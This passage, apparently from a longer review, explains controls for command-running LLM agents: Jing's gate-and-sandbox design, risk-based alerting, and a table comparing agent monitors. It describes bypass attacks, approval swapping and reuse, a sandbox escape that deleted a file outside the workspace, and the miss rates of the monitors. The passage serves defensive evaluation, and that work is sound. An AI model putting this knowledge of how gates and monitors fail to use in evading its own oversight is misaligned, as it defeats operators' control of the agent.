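Under separation of duties, an old accounting principle, whoever proposes a sensitive operation should not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to agents that run commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action. A gate then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, using 17 fixed rules and no language model. A separate program executes approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

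An approval covers only the exact bytes of the file the gate examined, and it can be used only once. Otherwise, an agent could get a harmless script approved and then swap in another, or reuse an old approval. Both attacks worked on early versions. An operating-system sandbox also limits where commands can write.

Jing tested several versions, and these are the main results. "Bypass" attacks disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file path in an unusual way.

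| Configuration | Bypass attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Normal tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

All six refusals of normal tasks came from the sandbox, because its configuration didn't match the gate's. The gate allowed writes to the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working directory, so some tasks failed after the gate had approved them.

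Matching the two lists would fix those six. Administrators' work is harder to sandbox because much of it happens outside any workspace. A sandbox like this one would stop a certificate renewal from writing to a system directory until someone widened the boundary, and an attacker could then write there too.

The table shows refusals but not interruptions, so the gate could have interrupted normal tasks despite its zero. Jing's main figures count a request for a person's approval as if the person had said yes, so a normal task that triggered one would count as completed. With only 54 normal tasks, the true refusal rate for the full design could be from 5% to 22%.

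The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result succeeded. That rate is nearly the same, but those five were not the attacks that the simulation had predicted would succeed. One of the five deleted a file outside the workspace because the sandbox restricted deletion only on the drive that held the workspace.

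For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval for dangerous actions and had them judge a smaller sample. They stopped at most 1 of 30 normal tasks but let through 90% to 100% of the bypass attacks. In those figures, a request for confirmation counts as approval, so the models look more permissive than they would be with a careful person present.

### Ranking alerts by risk

Triage happens after the operation, too late to block it. A security operations center can instead combine related alerts and review the riskiest first, an approach called risk-based alerting. The software company Splunk and its users have popularized it since 2018. Usually, each alert adds to a risk score for a user or machine, and analysts are notified when the score passes a threshold.

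Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, published what they describe as its first systematic test. They ranked individual alerts instead of using a threshold, and scored each one on five assumptions about attacks:

- The rule that raised the alert has a high severity.
- Many alerts affect the same machine within about a minute.
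- Many different kinds of alert affect it within about an hour.
- The kind of alert is rare.
- The alert doesn't recur on a regular schedule.

The last assumption is meant to push down alerts from scheduled maintenance, such as a nightly certificate check. The method uses no language model, and the only training data it needs are the examples used to set the weights.

The researchers used eight sets of alerts from five environments. One was a real company network with a simulated attack, and the others were test networks with simulated users. For each set, they chose the weights of the five scores using the other seven sets. The combined ranking put a random real alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average (an AUROC of 0.92), compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. Variety was the best single score, at 87%. Rarity and irregularity did no better than chance, so the assumption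 that would have helped the certificate check most is poorly supported.

In the set with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. An analyst who reviewed the top-ranked 10% would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. In another set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were real, and the analyst would have seen 50 of them, compared with about 8 when ranking by severity.

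This saves a lot of work, but most of the remaining alerts can still be false. In the first example, the top 10% is about 919 alerts, so around 95% of the alerts the analyst reviews are still false. In the second example, about 73% are false.

The best version of the ranking also has to wait about half an hour, because it uses alerts from both before and after the one it is scoring. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75. They call that drop manageable, but it removes nearly all of the advantage over ranking by severity. An attacker who knows about the system could also space out the steps of an attack to keep its score low. Some attacks set off few alerts even without that precaution. The cryptocurrency miner at the Illinois supercomputing center set off only one, so scores for the number and variety of alerts would not have raised its rank.

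Uetz and colleagues conclude that risk-based alerting can substantially reduce the number of false alerts analysts have to review, and so could reduce alert fatigue. They did not test it with analysts, who might distrust the ranking and keep checking low-ranked alerts.

### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies differ in what they require and in which error they make worse. Each row compares two versions of a system on the same test, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

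| Remedy | What it needs | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning check in auto mode, added to its filter | Another model call for each flagged action | 8.5% → 0.4% | 6.6% → 17% |
| SkillGate's judge, added to its screen | A pattern list and a model | 27.1% → 1.1% | 10.0% → 23.1% |
| Revised skill-vetter prompts, GPT-5.4 on MalSkillBench | An analysis of earlier errors | 44.2% → 5.8% | 7.1% → 4.2% |
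| Stated scope, Claude Code's checker | A user who writes down the limits | 42% → 2% | 67% → 8% |
| Agent-Sentry's first two layers, added to its tuned judge | Records of many earlier runs | 2.0% → 3.6% | 4.6% → 3.2% |
| Sandbox, added to Jing's other controls | Boundaries that fit the work | 0% → 11.1% | 30.8% → 7.7% |
| Risk-based alerting | Related alerts and time to wait for them | Depends on how many alerts analysts review | Depends on how many alerts analysts review |

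The kind of error a remedy adds depends on how it is built. A check that can only dismiss alarms will sometimes dismiss a correct one, as in auto mode and SkillGate, while a barrier that can only add refusals, like Jing's sandbox, will block some legitimate work. The remedies that reduced both missed threats and false alarms changed what the judge was asked or told, and they depended most on someone understanding the work well enough to describe it.

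An operator can combine a barrier with a judge so that each limits the other's drawbacks. Codex does this by reviewing actions that need to go outside its sandbox. Such a judge could have approved the six normal tasks that Jing's sandbox refused, but it might also have approved the attacks that the sandbox stopped.
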